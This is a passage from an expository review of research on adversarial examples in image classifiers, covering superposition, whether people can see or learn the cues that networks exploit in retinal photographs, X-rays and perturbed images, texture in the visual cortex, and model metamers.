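stripes = (1, 0), wheels = (−0.5, 0.87), feathers = (−0.5, −0.87)

If a picture contains feature i with strength a_i, the layer's state h is the sum of the directions v_i, each multiplied by its strength. The next layer reads feature j by multiplying h by the direction v_j, one coordinate at a time, and adding up the products:

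reading_j = v_j · h = a_j + Σ_(i≠j) a_i (v_j · v_i)

The last sum is interference from the other features. A picture with only stripes, at strength 1, gives h = (1, 0). The readings are 1 for stripes and −0.5 each for wheels and feathers. Many networks replace negative values with zero, which removes this interference. Three features can therefore fit into two dimensions as long as they seldom occur together.

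Suppose a picture contains no stripes, wheels or feathers, and an adversary pushes the layer by 1 in the direction opposite to stripes, to (−1, 0). The reading for stripes is −1, which the network discards. But the readings for wheels and feathers are now 0.5 each, so both features are active although nothing in the picture resembles a wheel or a feather.

With many features, small overlaps add up. Suppose one feature overlaps with 800 others by 0.1 each. A push of total size B on that feature alone changes its reading by B. If the adversary spreads the same push over all 801 features in the proportions that change the reading most, it changes by B · √(1 + 800 × 0.1²) = 3B. The 10,000 weak pixels add up in a similar way, but each pixel had a weak but real correlation with the category, whereas the 800 features may have nothing to do with the feature they activate.

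### Does superposition explain adversarial examples?

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list of features and then reconstruct it. The networks' vulnerability to perturbations more than tripled as superposition formed, meaning that the networks came to represent features as overlapping directions. More training data would not remove this weakness, because overlapping directions are the best solution when features are rare. Elhage and colleagues hesitated to say how much of the vulnerability of real networks comes from superposition.

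Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. Superposition occurs when a network represents more features than it has dimensions. They trained 30 small networks to store 100 features in 20 dimensions, varying how rare the features were from network to network. Rarer features led to more superposition, and vulnerability to adversarial examples rose with it, except for a dip where the features settled into opposite pairs. Adversarial training also reduced superposition, so in these networks superposition and vulnerability affect each other.

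In ResNet-18, a real classifier, Gorton and Lewis could test only how robustness affects superposition, because nobody has a way to adjust superposition there directly. They couldn't measure it directly either, so they trained sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to reconstruct a layer's activity from a small number of active features. The autoencoders did better on adversarially trained ResNets, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as a sign of less superposition. Ordinary adversarial examples also activated 2.8 times as many autoencoder features in the ResNet's last stage as clean pictures did.

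Both results fit the hypothesis, but the first also fits the account of Ilyas and colleagues. If adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, fewer features remain to share the same dimensions. The reduced superposition would then be a result of losing the non-robust features, not the cause of the robustness.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, built a task in which they could calculate the true label after any perturbation. Each input is a list of amounts of evidence for several categories, and the correct answer is the category with the largest total. The network passes this evidence through a layer with fewer dimensions than categories. The researchers calculated the best possible perturbation from the overlaps between categories in that layer. An ordinary attack found perturbations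 that pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for 6 categories in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 in 30 (1 is a perfect match). When the layer had as many dimensions as categories, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example.

The task may also explain why perturbations transfer between networks. When the inputs varied independently, networks with different starting weights arranged their directions differently, and only 5% of perturbations that fooled one network also fooled another. When the researchers made inputs occur together in pairs, the arrangements became more alike and transfer rose to 33%. When they placed the categories in a ring, so that neighbours tended to occur together, the arrangements became nearly identical and transfer reached 98%. Two networks can therefore share a weakness because similar data led them to arrange their directions in the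 same way, even if the perturbation contains no evidence for the target category.

Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary. They found no attacks without compression, but this doesn't show that superposition is necessary, because their task has no useful non-robust features for a network to learn.

In vision transformers with a narrow layer before the final scores, an attack that turned a truck into a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the one for "ship". The overlaps between category directions predicted such side effects. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 when the layer had 2 dimensions for the ten categories, and 0.16 when it had 10. Strong weight decay, a common training setting that keeps weights small, had a similar effect. It reduced the number of dimensions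 the network effectively used from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79.

This is weaker evidence than the synthetic task. In two dimensions there are few ways to move from "truck" to "car" without changing other scores, so a high correlation is expected. The correlation also does not measure how much easier the overlaps make an attack, and the network with two dimensions was only 58.7% accurate. Ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers have far more dimensions than categories in their last layer and are still easy to fool. If superposition is the reason, much of it must involve features other than the categories, or occur in earlier layers.

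### Which findings conflict

Most of these results are compatible. Nakkiran's perturbations and those of Ilyas and colleagues were found by different searches, and the same network can be vulnerable to both. Superposition can also coexist with non-robust features, because the features that a network packs together may include non-robust ones, and correlations in the data influence which features overlap.

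The fixed-label experiment is harder to explain by superposition alone. If perturbations towards "deer" only activated unrelated features that overlap with deer, a new network trained on the perturbed images should learn associations that fail on real deer. Gorton and Lewis answer that adversarial attacks encode mixtures of "genuinely useful circuits", but they did not test this, and it would make useful features part of the explanation again.

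Li and colleagues disagree with Ilyas and colleagues less than the title of their paper suggests, because Li's group uses a stricter standard for what counts as a real feature. The Li group's results do conflict with the idea that the data alone determine which features make a network vulnerable. A faint pattern can predict the category in new photographs but matter only to networks trained in a particular way, so a feature can be both in the data and in the network.

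Researchers still disagree about what the useful perturbations consist of. Springer and colleagues have good evidence that some are fragments of patterns people can see, but their experiment does not measure how many are, or how many reflect regularities unrelated to anything visible.

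## Can people see these features, or learn to?

Springer and colleagues suggest that some of the faint patterns that fool networks are fragments of visible ones. If so, people may be able to respond to them too. Researchers have tested people on visible cues that they do not normally use, cues that specialists had overlooked, and perturbations near the limit of vision. The results depend heavily on the task. Noticing that two pictures differ is much easier than naming a category from the difference, and a cue that everyone can see may still be too hard to learn.

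### Visible cues that people fail to learn

People can often name an animal from a patch of its fur, but they have had years to learn what fur looks like. Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022), in *Feature blindness*, tested whether people would start using an unfamiliar cue if it was the best one available. They invented five categories of object. Each object consisted of 30 to 55 coloured patches that formed five straight segments, and each category had its own shape, defined by how the segments were arranged.

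Each category also had a second cue. In the first experiment it was a patch of a particular colour in a particular place. In the second it was the colour of one segment, in the third the average size of the patches, and in the fourth the colour of the whole object. Everything else varied from picture to picture.

Twenty-five people took part in each version of each experiment. They saw a picture for one second, chose one of the five categories and then learned whether they were right. After every 60 training pictures they took a test without feedback. Some test pictures had only the shape, and some had only the second cue, with the segments scattered at random. Others combined the shape of one category with the second cue of another. Someone who had learned only the shapes would have to guess on the scattered pictures and would score about 20%.

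That is what happened with the first three cues. When both cues always predicted the category, people scored between 20% and 24% on the scattered pictures. The researchers then scattered the segments in a fifth of the training pictures too, so shape predicted the category in 80% of the training pictures and the second cue predicted it in all of them. People still followed shape, and scored 18% to 24% when only the second cue was available.

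The colour of the whole object was the exception. When colour and shape were equally good cues, 12 of the 25 people relied on shape and 13 on colour. When colour was the better cue, 7 still relied on shape. Almost nobody used both cues.

A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on 2,000 of these pictures did the reverse. It relied more on the second cue even when shape was equally reliable, and used that cue almost exclusively when shape was less reliable.

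Malhotra and colleagues compared both with an ideal learner that has no preferences. This learner counts how often each value of a feature occurs in a category and estimates its probability as

P(value k | category) = (N_k + 1) / Σ_v (N_v + 1)

N_k is the number of training pictures in the category that have value k, and the sum covers all possible values. If there are five possible shapes and all ten training pictures in a category have shape A, the estimate is 11/15 for shape A and 1/15 for each of the others. The learner multiplies these estimates across all the features, so it learns every useful cue at once.

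People had only a modest incentive to look for the better cue. Someone who went by shape and guessed on the scattered pictures would be right on 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 84% of the training pictures, and might settle for that. But in a further experiment the researchers scattered the segments in every picture, so shape was no help. After 500 training pictures, people who had to learn the colour of the whole object scored 99%, and those who had to learn patch size scored 52%. Those who had to learn the colour of one segment scored 21%, and those who had to learn a single patch scored 17%. Guessing would give about 20%, so neither of these groups had learned anything, whereas the network learned all four cues.

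Malhotra and colleagues then told new participants which kind of cue to look for, showed them two examples, gave them three seconds per picture and offered a larger bonus. Scores for the segment and the single patch stayed at chance. Eyesight was not the problem, because people in a pilot study who looked at a highlighted patch and then clicked on the same position in another picture typically missed its centre by only a quarter of the patch's width.

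### Is it experience or a limit on memory?

People might prefer shape because shape has served them well all their lives. Malhotra and colleagues argue that the limits of human memory and attention also matter. To learn the segment cue, for instance, a person may have to remember five colours from one picture and compare them with the colours in the next, while networks have no comparable limit.

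The experiments without shape support this argument well, because the participants failed even though they had nothing else to learn. By contrast, people could learn patch size at least partly when it was the only cue, but they learned nothing about it when shape was available. So people can fail to use a visible cue because they prefer another one or because they cannot learn to use it in the time they have.

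To give a network the relevant experience, the researchers also took a ResNet-50 trained on stylised pictures, which make a network favour shape, and taught it the new objects. It relied on shape more than the ordinary network did, but it switched to the second cue when that cue predicted better, even with every layer except the last frozen.

This is weaker evidence against experience as the explanation, because freezing the layers preserves the features a network computes, but the new last layer starts with no bias toward any of them. A lifetime of naming objects may teach people which features are worth trying as well as how to see them. The amount of practice also differed, since the network went through its pictures until it stopped improving, while people in the main experiments saw 300. Malhotra and colleagues accept that, with much more training, some people might switch to a cue such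 as patch size.

### Sex in retinal photographs

Malhotra and colleagues knew which cue they wanted people to learn, but nobody knew which cue to point out in retinal photographs. Researchers usually report how well a network tells men's retinas from women's as an AUC, the share of random male–female pairs that it ranks correctly. In 2018, a network that Poplin and colleagues trained on almost 1.8 million photographs reached an AUC of 0.97, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

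Networks do worse with more varied patients. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021) obtained an AUC of 0.80 at a Swiss eye clinic, where they included every disease and level of image quality (*Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*). When Korot and colleagues tested their network on patients of a London eye hospital, it was correct for 85.4% of those with a healthy fovea (the centre of sharp vision) and 69.4% of those with foveal disease. The fovea may therefore contain part of the cue, although disease could also lower accuracy in other ways.

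The first attempts to teach people had little success. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, trained a network that identified a person's sex correctly 82.9% of the time. They covered parts of the photographs with grey squares to see which parts affected its answer, and looked through hundreds of photographs that it had classified correctly and with confidence. This drew their attention to the angles between the blood vessels near the optic disc, the bright spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye. They also tested whether the network relied on a genetic difference. In most women, one of the two X chromosomes is switched off at random in each cell, which might leave a pattern in the retina. But the network classified 33 of 36 people with only one X chromosome (Turner syndrome) as female, so it evidently did not need such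 a pattern.

Dieck and colleagues then put a quiz online. It explained the vessel angles, gave 50 practice photographs with feedback and tested people on 50 more. The 210 participants averaged 54%, slightly better than guessing. The best scored around 70%, and ophthalmologists did no better than anyone else.

Delavari and colleagues were more systematic. They trained a VGG-16 to recognise sex, then made heat maps of the regions it relied on and used a program to alter photographs so that the network would classify them as more male or more female. From these pictures they guessed 14 properties that might differ between the sexes. They measured all 14 in 100 new photographs, where nine differed as expected, then measured those nine in another 400, where five did. Men's retinal vessels were longer in total, had more branches and branching points, and covered more of the upper quadrant on the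 temple side. The area around the optic disc was also darker in men.

The second round of measurement weeded out chance findings. In the first 100 photographs, for example, the optic disc was clearly larger in men, but the next 400 showed no reliable difference.

Twenty-six ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs then took a test. In each of 100 rounds, they saw one male and one female retina side by side and tried to pick the male one. After about 15 minutes of training, which consisted of a short presentation on the differences and 50 practice rounds with feedback, they took the test again.

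| | Before training | During practice | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 74.3% | 65.9% |
| Non-experts | 52.0% | 80.2% | 66.2% |

Both groups clearly learned something, but the ophthalmologists' years of looking at retinas gave them no advantage. The improvement over Dieck's quiz is smaller than it looks, because choosing between two photographs is easier than judging one. Under the usual statistical model, a person who chooses correctly in 66% of pairs would judge about 61% of single photographs correctly.

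It is less certain that people learned the five differences, which are small. Men averaged 349 branching points and women 333, with a standard deviation of about 55. If the counts follow a bell curve, always guessing that the retina with more branching points is the man's would be right for about 58% of pairs. Using all five differences would give about 65% if they were independent, but probably less, since three of them describe the same branching vessels. People who scored 66% may have learned something else from the practice rounds, or the test photographs may have been easier than average. Everyone received both the presentation and the practice, so the effects of the two cannot be separated.

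### What the remaining gap may contain

A score on pairs can be compared directly with an AUC. The trained participants did about as well as the network they had learned from, which had an AUC of 0.66 on one set of photographs and 0.73 on another. Delavari and colleagues think people may have learned everything that was extracted from the network. But the participants scored about 30 points below the 2018 network.

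Part of the gap probably reflects how little the teaching network had learned. It trained on 3,306 photographs, while Poplin's network trained on about 540 times as many. The researchers also chose their 14 guesses by looking at heat maps. Other networks seem to rely on the macula, the area around the fovea, but none of the guesses concerned its structure beyond the vessels.

More measurements narrow the gap. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* describes a regression on 42 properties, including vessel angles, the shape of the optic disc and the colours around it. The regression scored 80.4%, apparently also an AUC. Women tended to have more oval discs, vessels closer to the fovea and a greener background around the disc. A person could see each of these differences, but would have to weigh 42 small ones at once, and Malhotra's participants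 found that kind of task impossible with far fewer.

The rest may include signals that people cannot see. Korot's network correctly classified 77.0% of the photographs that specialists had rejected as too poor to grade, compared with 86.5% of the good ones. Korot and colleagues suggest that it responds to slight variations in brightness. This is plausible, because Mouton's group found features in other medical images that tiny perturbations can reverse. But Munk and colleagues checked 260 of their network's predictions by hand, and only 25 of 54 were right when the optic disc and macula were not visible. The cue may survive poor image quality, but apparently only if the photograph shows these structures.

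### Race in X-rays

Researchers have not found even a partial set of visible differences that people could learn to use to identify self-reported race from X-rays. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict whether patients had described themselves as Asian, Black or White. They treat race as a social category, not a biological one, which makes it more puzzling that a chest X-ray reveals it. The networks reached AUCs of 0.94 to 0.99 on three large collections of chest X-rays and stayed above 0.91 on a collection from a different source. Radiologists generally believe the task is almost impossible for people.

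Gichoya and colleagues looked for ordinary explanations, such as differences in body build or disease. They trained classifiers on each kind of information without the images, and they also altered the images.

| What the classifier received | AUC |
|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.94–0.99 |
| Body-mass index | 0.52–0.55 |
| Diagnoses | 0.57–0.61 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and body build together | 0.64–0.65 |
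| Chest X-ray without its brightest areas, mostly bone | 0.94–0.96 |
| Mammogram | 0.78–0.81 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |

None of these factors comes close to explaining the networks' success. The networks also did well when all the images came from one hospital or one type of machine. But the AUC fell to 0.75 when the networks were trained on a set with the same mix of diseases in every group. Although balancing the diseases may have left fewer images to learn from, the drop is large enough that it is hard to rule out disease as part of the explanation. The researchers also acknowledge that removing the brightest areas may have left some bone behind.

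They then filtered the images by spatial frequency. A low-pass filter of diameter 10 keeps only waves with up to about five light-dark cycles across the picture, and accuracy began to fall seriously at around that diameter. High-pass filters removed the coarse structure instead. Networks trained on the high-pass images still did well at a diameter of 100, when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the images were X-rays. Most single pieces of a 3 by 3 grid were almost as informative as the whole image, and some information remained in images of only 4 by 4 pixels.

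Information about race is therefore spread across coarse and fine detail and across most of the chest. But as with Yin's filtered photographs, the tests show which information is sufficient for a prediction, not which information a network uses when it has the complete picture. They also don't show that people can't see the cue. Raising the contrast might make the fine detail visible, and someone who knew what to look for might see a difference in overall brightness or contrast that remains at 4 by 4 pixels.

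Gichoya and colleagues could not identify the cause. They suggest that many small differences may add up, as they seem to in the retina. They also say that staff imaged all patients in two of the collections the same way, "presumably independently of race". Their other tests support this assumption but do not prove it.

### Guessing a machine's answer

The cue in the medical images occurs naturally, but in adversarial images a program creates it, so researchers know which category a network will assign and can ask whether people agree. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, began with 48 pictures that a program had evolved until AlexNet confidently classified them as familiar things. The pictures look like abstract patterns, such as a round golden blob that AlexNet classified as a bagel.

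Participants guessed which label the machine had given. When choosing between the machine's label and a random one from the same set, they picked the machine's label 74% of the time. When the alternative was the machine's second-ranked label, such as "pretzel" for the golden blob, most people still picked its top label more than half the time. In another experiment, participants chose among all 48 labels, and Zhou and Firestone report that 88% of them picked the machine's label more often than chance would predict.

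Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed these results and found that the last figure gives an exaggerated impression. Guessing among 48 labels yields one match in 48 on average, so anyone with two matches counted as agreeing with the machine, as did half of those with exactly one. By this method, 45% of blindfolded participants would count as agreeing. The average person matched the machine on about 10% of the pictures, well above the 2% expected from guessing, but nobody matched it on as many as half.

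Dujmović and colleagues then replaced the random alternative labels with ones that shared a feature with the picture. For example, one picture that networks classify as a volcano contains a glowing orange curve. The choices for it were "volcano", "missile", "table lamp" and "lighter", all of which might involve such a curve. The table gives average agreement in both studies.

| Task | Guessing | Agreement with the machine |
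|---|---|---|
| Machine's label or a random one | 50% | 74% |
| Machine's first or second choice | 50% | 62% |
| One of 48 labels | 2% | 10% |
| One of four labels, the others random | 25% | 50% |
| One of four labels, the others chosen to fit | 25% | 28.5% |

People seem to have used a visible property, such as the orange curve, to rule out labels that did not fit it. This method works against random labels but cannot rule out "missile", which also fits the curve. The researchers picked the competing labels to be hard to rule out this way, so a low score was likely. But the network could choose from the same labels and hundreds of others, and it was more than 99% confident in "volcano".

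Agreement also depended on the picture. For each of ten categories, Dujmović and colleagues took the most and the least convincing of five evolved pictures. The network was equally confident about both, but people agreed with it much more often than chance on the convincing ones and less often than chance on the others. On new pictures that looked like television static, agreement was at chance, and people did not reliably agree with the networks on any single picture. People were no better at matching the networks' labels on pictures that fooled at least nine out of ten networks.

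Zhou and Firestone found that people matched eight older pictures of television-like static to a classifier's labels better than chance, and that scores rose from the first label to the last. They suggest that people might learn to decipher such images with practice. However, all eight pictures stayed on the screen while the labels changed, so people could also have improved by ruling out pictures they had already used.

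The two studies disagree more about what counts as agreement between people and classifiers than about the data. Zhou and Firestone compare the pictures to a cloud that resembles a dog but that no one would mistake for one, and point out that a classifier has to choose a label whether a picture only resembles an object or appears to be one. They do not claim that people recognise the objects. Dujmović and colleagues show that the resemblance is usually too vague to single out one category.

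Neither study provides much evidence about imperceptible cues, because people can see the blobs, curves and static. Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could decipher a faint perturbation spread over a whole photograph. They added that people might fail because of the limits of the eye, or even of the screen, rather than because they classify what they see differently from networks.

### Choosing between two perturbed photographs

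Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, tested perturbations of that kind. In their first experiment, 38 people saw photographs very briefly and chose between, for example, "dog" and "cat". When a dog photograph had a perturbation towards "cat", people's error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher than when it had the same perturbation upside down. But the perturbations changed each pixel value by up to 32 of 255 brightness steps, which is plainly visible and may have hidden parts of the dog.

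In the next three experiments, each with about 390 people, the limit was 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps, and people could look for as long as they liked. They saw two versions of the same photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like a given category. Both versions showed the same subject, so the subject could not help them choose.

In one experiment, people compared two versions of the same picture, such as one of a cat. The perturbation made one version more catlike to the networks and the other less catlike. People chose the version that the networks favoured about 54% of the time, averaged over all perturbation sizes. This could happen if the perturbation simply sharpened one picture and blurred the other.

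In another, the photograph showed something else, and the researchers compared a perturbation towards "cat" with its mirror image. The mirror image has the same strength and patterns, but the patterns no longer line up with the photograph. People chose the unflipped version about 56% of the time. It also looked slightly more distorted to them, though a separate control experiment indicated they were not choosing by distortion.

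The third has the best control. One version of an omelette image, for example, was perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". People sometimes had to choose the more catlike version and sometimes the more trucklike one. Someone who always picked the version that looked more distorted would be right on one question and wrong on the other, averaging 50%. People averaged about 56%, so their choices must have depended on the category in the question.

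The effect was reliable even with changes of only 2 steps, but it was tiny. In the third experiment, with changes this small, people chose as the networks would 52% of the time, while a network not used to make the perturbations did so 85.3% of the time. A person would score 52% by seeing the resemblance in 4 out of 100 pairs and guessing on the rest, and the network's score corresponds to seeing it in about 71. Inattention explains some of the human shortfall, but surely not most of it.

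By the strict definition, these perturbations are perceptible, at least when people can take their time comparing two versions. People can detect something in them that is related to the category, but this is far from recognising the category. Participants who had to classify a single perturbed photograph made few mistakes, even at 16 steps. People can judge one omelette to be slightly more catlike than another without seeing a cat in either.

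The cue may not be specific to cats. Each pair of categories in the third experiment combined an animal with a manufactured object (sheep and chair, dog and bottle, cat and truck, elephant and clock), so a general difference, such as more curved or more straight lines, might be enough to tell them apart. A choice between cat and dog perturbations would be a harder test. The orange curve in the volcano picture similarly narrows down the possibilities without identifying the object.

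There is some evidence that faint contours matter. Veerabadran and colleagues made perturbations of 16 steps with a convolutional network and with a network that uses self-attention, then asked people which perturbed image looked more like the target category. People chose the self-attention version in about 61% of pairs. Its perturbations contained more edges and tended to follow the outlines in the photograph. But the correlation between people's choices and the difference in edge strength was only 0.16, so most of what guided their choices remains unidentified.

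## Do classifiers represent images as human vision does?

Most of the experiments so far compared people's answers with those of networks. Answers alone do not show whether the two process a picture in the same way, because different processing can lead to the same label, and vice versa. Neuroscientists have therefore compared activity in the brain with activity in the layers of a network. They found that parts of the visual brain also respond strongly to texture, which complicates the usual claim that people go by shape and networks by texture.

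### Texture in the visual cortex

Signals from the eye pass through a series of brain areas called the ventral stream, which in monkeys ends in the inferotemporal (IT) cortex. People have corresponding regions, some of which respond more to one category, such as faces or places, than to others. Neuroscientists widely believe that these category-selective regions underlie object perception. If they do, they should respond differently to a photograph of an object and a jumble of the same details.

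Jagadeesh and Gardner (2022), in *Texture-like representation of objects in human visual cortex*, compared human vision with image classifiers using synthetic images that contained the complex features of a photograph in scrambled positions. People easily picked out the real object from among the scrambled versions. Programs that received only brain activity from category-selective regions, or only the activity of convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, could not. These programs could still tell different categories apart, so noisy recordings do not explain the failure.

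The best networks did almost as well as people on a similar task using the visual anagrams of Doshi and colleagues, which are images that also differ only in how their parts are arranged.

Recordings from monkeys agree with the human scans. *Texture bias in primate ventral visual cortex* reports recordings from the IT cortex of rhesus macaques that viewed objects varying independently in shape, texture and pose. The neurons responded reliably to both shape and texture, but a decoder recovered texture more accurately. The researchers also used the responses to perform a matching task, in which one of two pictures shared the sample's shape and the other its texture. The responses consistently grouped the pictures by texture, about as strongly as networks did.

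The result may depend on the objects, since any system would tend to rely on texture if the textures were very distinct and the shapes rather similar. Monkeys also categorise differently from people. According to Wang (2026), in *Visual Categorization*, they can apply many rules to new pictures, such as animate versus inanimate, but not culturally defined ones. In this respect they behave more like networks trained on images alone than like people.

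In *Deep Neural Networks Are Predictive of Neural Data Through Textures*, Loke, Soerensen and colleagues (2024) recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 57 people while they viewed 200 photographs in three versions: the original, a jumble that kept only its texture, and the object without its background. Each picture appeared for a tenth of a second.

Electrodes and network units don't obviously correspond, so the researchers compared how brains and networks respond to pairs of pictures. For every pair, they calculated how much the brain responses differed and how much a network's responses differed, and recorded the results in two tables. The tables agree if, for example, a cat and a dog produce similar activity in both systems, while a cat and a lorry produce dissimilar activity in both. They fitted a formula that predicts the brain's table from the network's, then tested it on new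 people and new pictures.

For all five networks tested, including a vision transformer, responses to jumbled versions of photographs predicted the brain activity of people viewing the originals almost as well as responses to the originals did. Loke and colleagues conclude that networks predict brain activity largely because both networks and brains are sensitive to texture. However, the jumbled versions probably also share simpler properties with the originals, such as colour and contrast, which could account for some of this predictive success.

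*Shared texture-like representations, not global form, underlie deep neural network alignment* (2026) likewise attributes the match between networks and human visual processing to texture-like representations. The paper notes that making a network better at recognising objects does not reliably make it better at predicting neural responses, which would be surprising if the match came from a shared way of recognising objects.

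### How behaviour can follow shape anyway

A brain area can respond mostly to texture even though the person identifies objects by shape, because later processing may weight the area's signals differently. Suppose an area describes each picture with two numbers. The first is 3 for cat fur and −3 for elephant skin, and the second is 1 for a cat's outline and −1 for an elephant's. An ordinary cat produces (3, 1), an elephant with cat fur (3, −1), and a cat with elephant skin (−3, 1). The ordinary cat's response is 2 units from the furry elephant's and 6 units from the elephant-skinned cat's, so grouping by overall similarity would put the ordinary cat with the furry elephant.

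If a later area divides the surface number by ten before comparing the pictures, the distances become 2 and 0.6, and the two cats are now the closer pair. The first area's activity has not changed, and texture still dominates it.

Some evidence from people supports this account. When Jagadeesh and Gardner weighted the activity of the category-selective regions differently for each image, the result became more sensitive to the natural arrangement of features. The activity therefore contained information that a simple comparison had missed. In *Texture and object representation for human visual perception*, Jagadeesh (2022) suggests that attention and the current task select and combine the features that the cortex extracts. *Texture bias in primate ventral visual cortex* also proposes that further processing, perhaps beyond IT, accounts for the use of shape.

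Hermann and colleagues recovered more information about shape from a network's later layers than its answers reflected. So people and networks might extract similar features and differ mainly in how they use them. But their shared sensitivity to texture is weak evidence for this, because they could still disagree about which textures are alike.

### Do networks group textures as people do?

De Paolis and colleagues found that Gram matrices match people's texture categories poorly. They also checked whether networks that resemble the brain in other ways do better. They measured that resemblance with Brain-Score, a set of tests that measure how well a network predicts neural responses and behaviour in object recognition.

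Across 12 convolutional networks, the correlations between the texture result and seven Brain-Score measures ranged from −0.03 to −0.26, and none was statistically reliable. With only 12 networks, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.58 to be reliable, so the analysis could have missed a moderate relationship. Still, there is no sign in these results that a higher Brain-Score goes with more human-like texture groups.

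De Paolis, Baroni and colleagues (2026), in *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models*, compared networks with people's judgements. They made three synthetic versions of each texture photograph. The simplest was a pattern of black and white squares that preserved only relationships between neighbouring pixels. Another was a greyscale texture that preserved correlations between patterns at several scales. The most detailed was a colour texture that matched the photograph's Gram matrices in VGG-19.

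Fifty-one people did a task in which they saw three greyscale pictures for 200 milliseconds, two of one type and one of another, and picked the odd one out. They easily distinguished the black and white squares from the rest, but had more trouble distinguishing the photographs and the two richer synthetic types from one another.

For the networks, the researchers calculated how well closeness in one set of responses predicts closeness in another. They took each picture's nearest neighbour in the first set and looked up how near it was in the second:

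imbalance = (2/N²) Σ_i r_i

N is the number of pictures. Picture i has a nearest neighbour in the first set, and r_i is that neighbour's rank by closeness to picture i in the second set. If every picture has the same nearest neighbour in both sets, every rank is 1 and the imbalance is close to 0. If the sets are unrelated, the average rank is about N/2 and the imbalance is about 1. With 100 pictures and an average rank of 5, the imbalance is 0.1.

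The researchers tested three transformers: CLIP, DINOv2 and iGPT, which learns to generate pictures. In all three, two photographs that were close together usually had synthetic versions that were also close together. CLIP's imbalance was 0.1 or less among the photographs and the two richer synthetic types, and about 0.65 when one type was the black and white squares. VGG-19's was about 0.9 or more for every pair of types. The transformers' values correlated strongly with how well people told the types apart, but VGG-19's did not.

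The researchers suggest that the transformers' architecture explains the difference, because attention combines information from across the image. The evidence for this is limited. VGG-19 was the only convolutional network in the study and the only network trained purely to assign category labels. Each correlation used just six pairs of texture types.

The researchers also averaged each transformer's responses over all positions in the picture, but they describe no such step for VGG-19. A synthetic texture has its details in new places, which changes VGG-19's responses at each position even if its detectors respond to the same details overall. This probably affected VGG-19's score, because the network scored poorly even on a synthetic type built to match its own Gram matrices.

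The measurements for people and networks also differ, because people judged whether a picture was of a different type, while imbalance doesn't measure whether a network can tell the types apart. A network that placed all the greyscale versions far from the photographs would tell them apart perfectly, but its imbalance could still be close to 0 if the greyscale versions kept the same neighbours among themselves.

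### Model metamers

All these comparisons start with pictures that a researcher chose or designed. Another approach lets the network determine the picture. Vision scientists use the word "metamers" for stimuli that differ physically but that people cannot tell apart, such as two mixtures of light that produce the same colour. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) created metamers for neural networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*.

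To make a model metamer, a program records the responses F(x) of one stage of a network to a photograph x. It then starts from random noise x′ and adjusts the pixels step by step, without changing the network, to reduce

distance = ‖F(x′) − F(x)‖ / ‖F(x)‖

The researchers accepted a resulting image only if the network gave it the same label as the photograph and responded to the two far more similarly than to random pairs of pictures.

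If two images produce the same output at one stage of a network, they also match at every later stage. For example, if a stage only adds two pixels together, the pairs (3, 5) and (7, 1) both give 8, and no later stage can recover which pair it was. Every recognition system has to discard some differences, because a cat is still a cat when it moves to the left or the light changes. Model metamers, which are images made to match a photograph at some stage of a network, show which differences that network discards. If people ignore the same differences, they should recognise the metamer as the same kind of thing as the photograph.

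About 20 people took part in each experiment and assigned the images to 16 categories, so guessing would be right 6% of the time. Metamers from the early stages of standard networks looked much like the original photographs, and people recognised them. Recognition declined from stage to stage and was near chance by the final one. Many of the late metamers look like noise, and people's wrong answers followed no reliable pattern. The networks recognised these metamers as accurately as the photographs. Feather and colleagues obtained similar results with sounds and speech-recognition networks.

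They also tested networks with other kinds of training.

| Training | How well people recognised metamers from late stages |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, on ImageNet | Near chance |
| Ordinary, on larger collections | Near chance |
| Without labels, by matching altered copies of a picture | Near chance, though some metamers from middle stages were more recognisable |
| On stylised pictures | No better than after ordinary training |
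| With random perturbations | Without the benefit of adversarial training |
| With adversarial perturbations | Clearly better, but still worse than photographs |

Training on stylised pictures greatly raises a network's shape bias. If people could not recognise the metamers because networks prefer texture, this training should have made the metamers easier to recognise.

Adversarial training made metamers more recognisable to people, but apparently not because it makes networks robust. Across 26 networks, robustness and recognisability had a correlation of 0.73, mostly because of the difference between networks with and without adversarial training. Within a separate set of 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically reliable. Feather and colleagues also compared two versions of AlexNet that were about equally robust. People recognised metamers much better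 from the version that filtered out fine detail before reducing the resolution than from the version that began with filters modelled on the primary visual cortex.

Robustness and recognisable metamers are different requirements. A robust network gives the same label to pictures that people cannot tell apart. The metamer test checks whether people would give the same label to metamers, which are pictures that the network represents identically. A program that labels every picture "cat" is perfectly robust but fails the metamer test, because all pictures are metamers at its output. A program that copies its input passes the metamer test, because each picture's only metamer is itself, but it does not recognise anything.

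### Are the differences peculiar to each network?

Feather and colleagues also tested each network on the metamers of all the others. Other networks generally could not recognise metamers from the late stages of an ordinary ResNet-50. Across 219 stages of the visual networks, the metamers that other networks recognised were largely the same ones that people did. Many of the ways a network differs from people are therefore also ways it differs from other networks.

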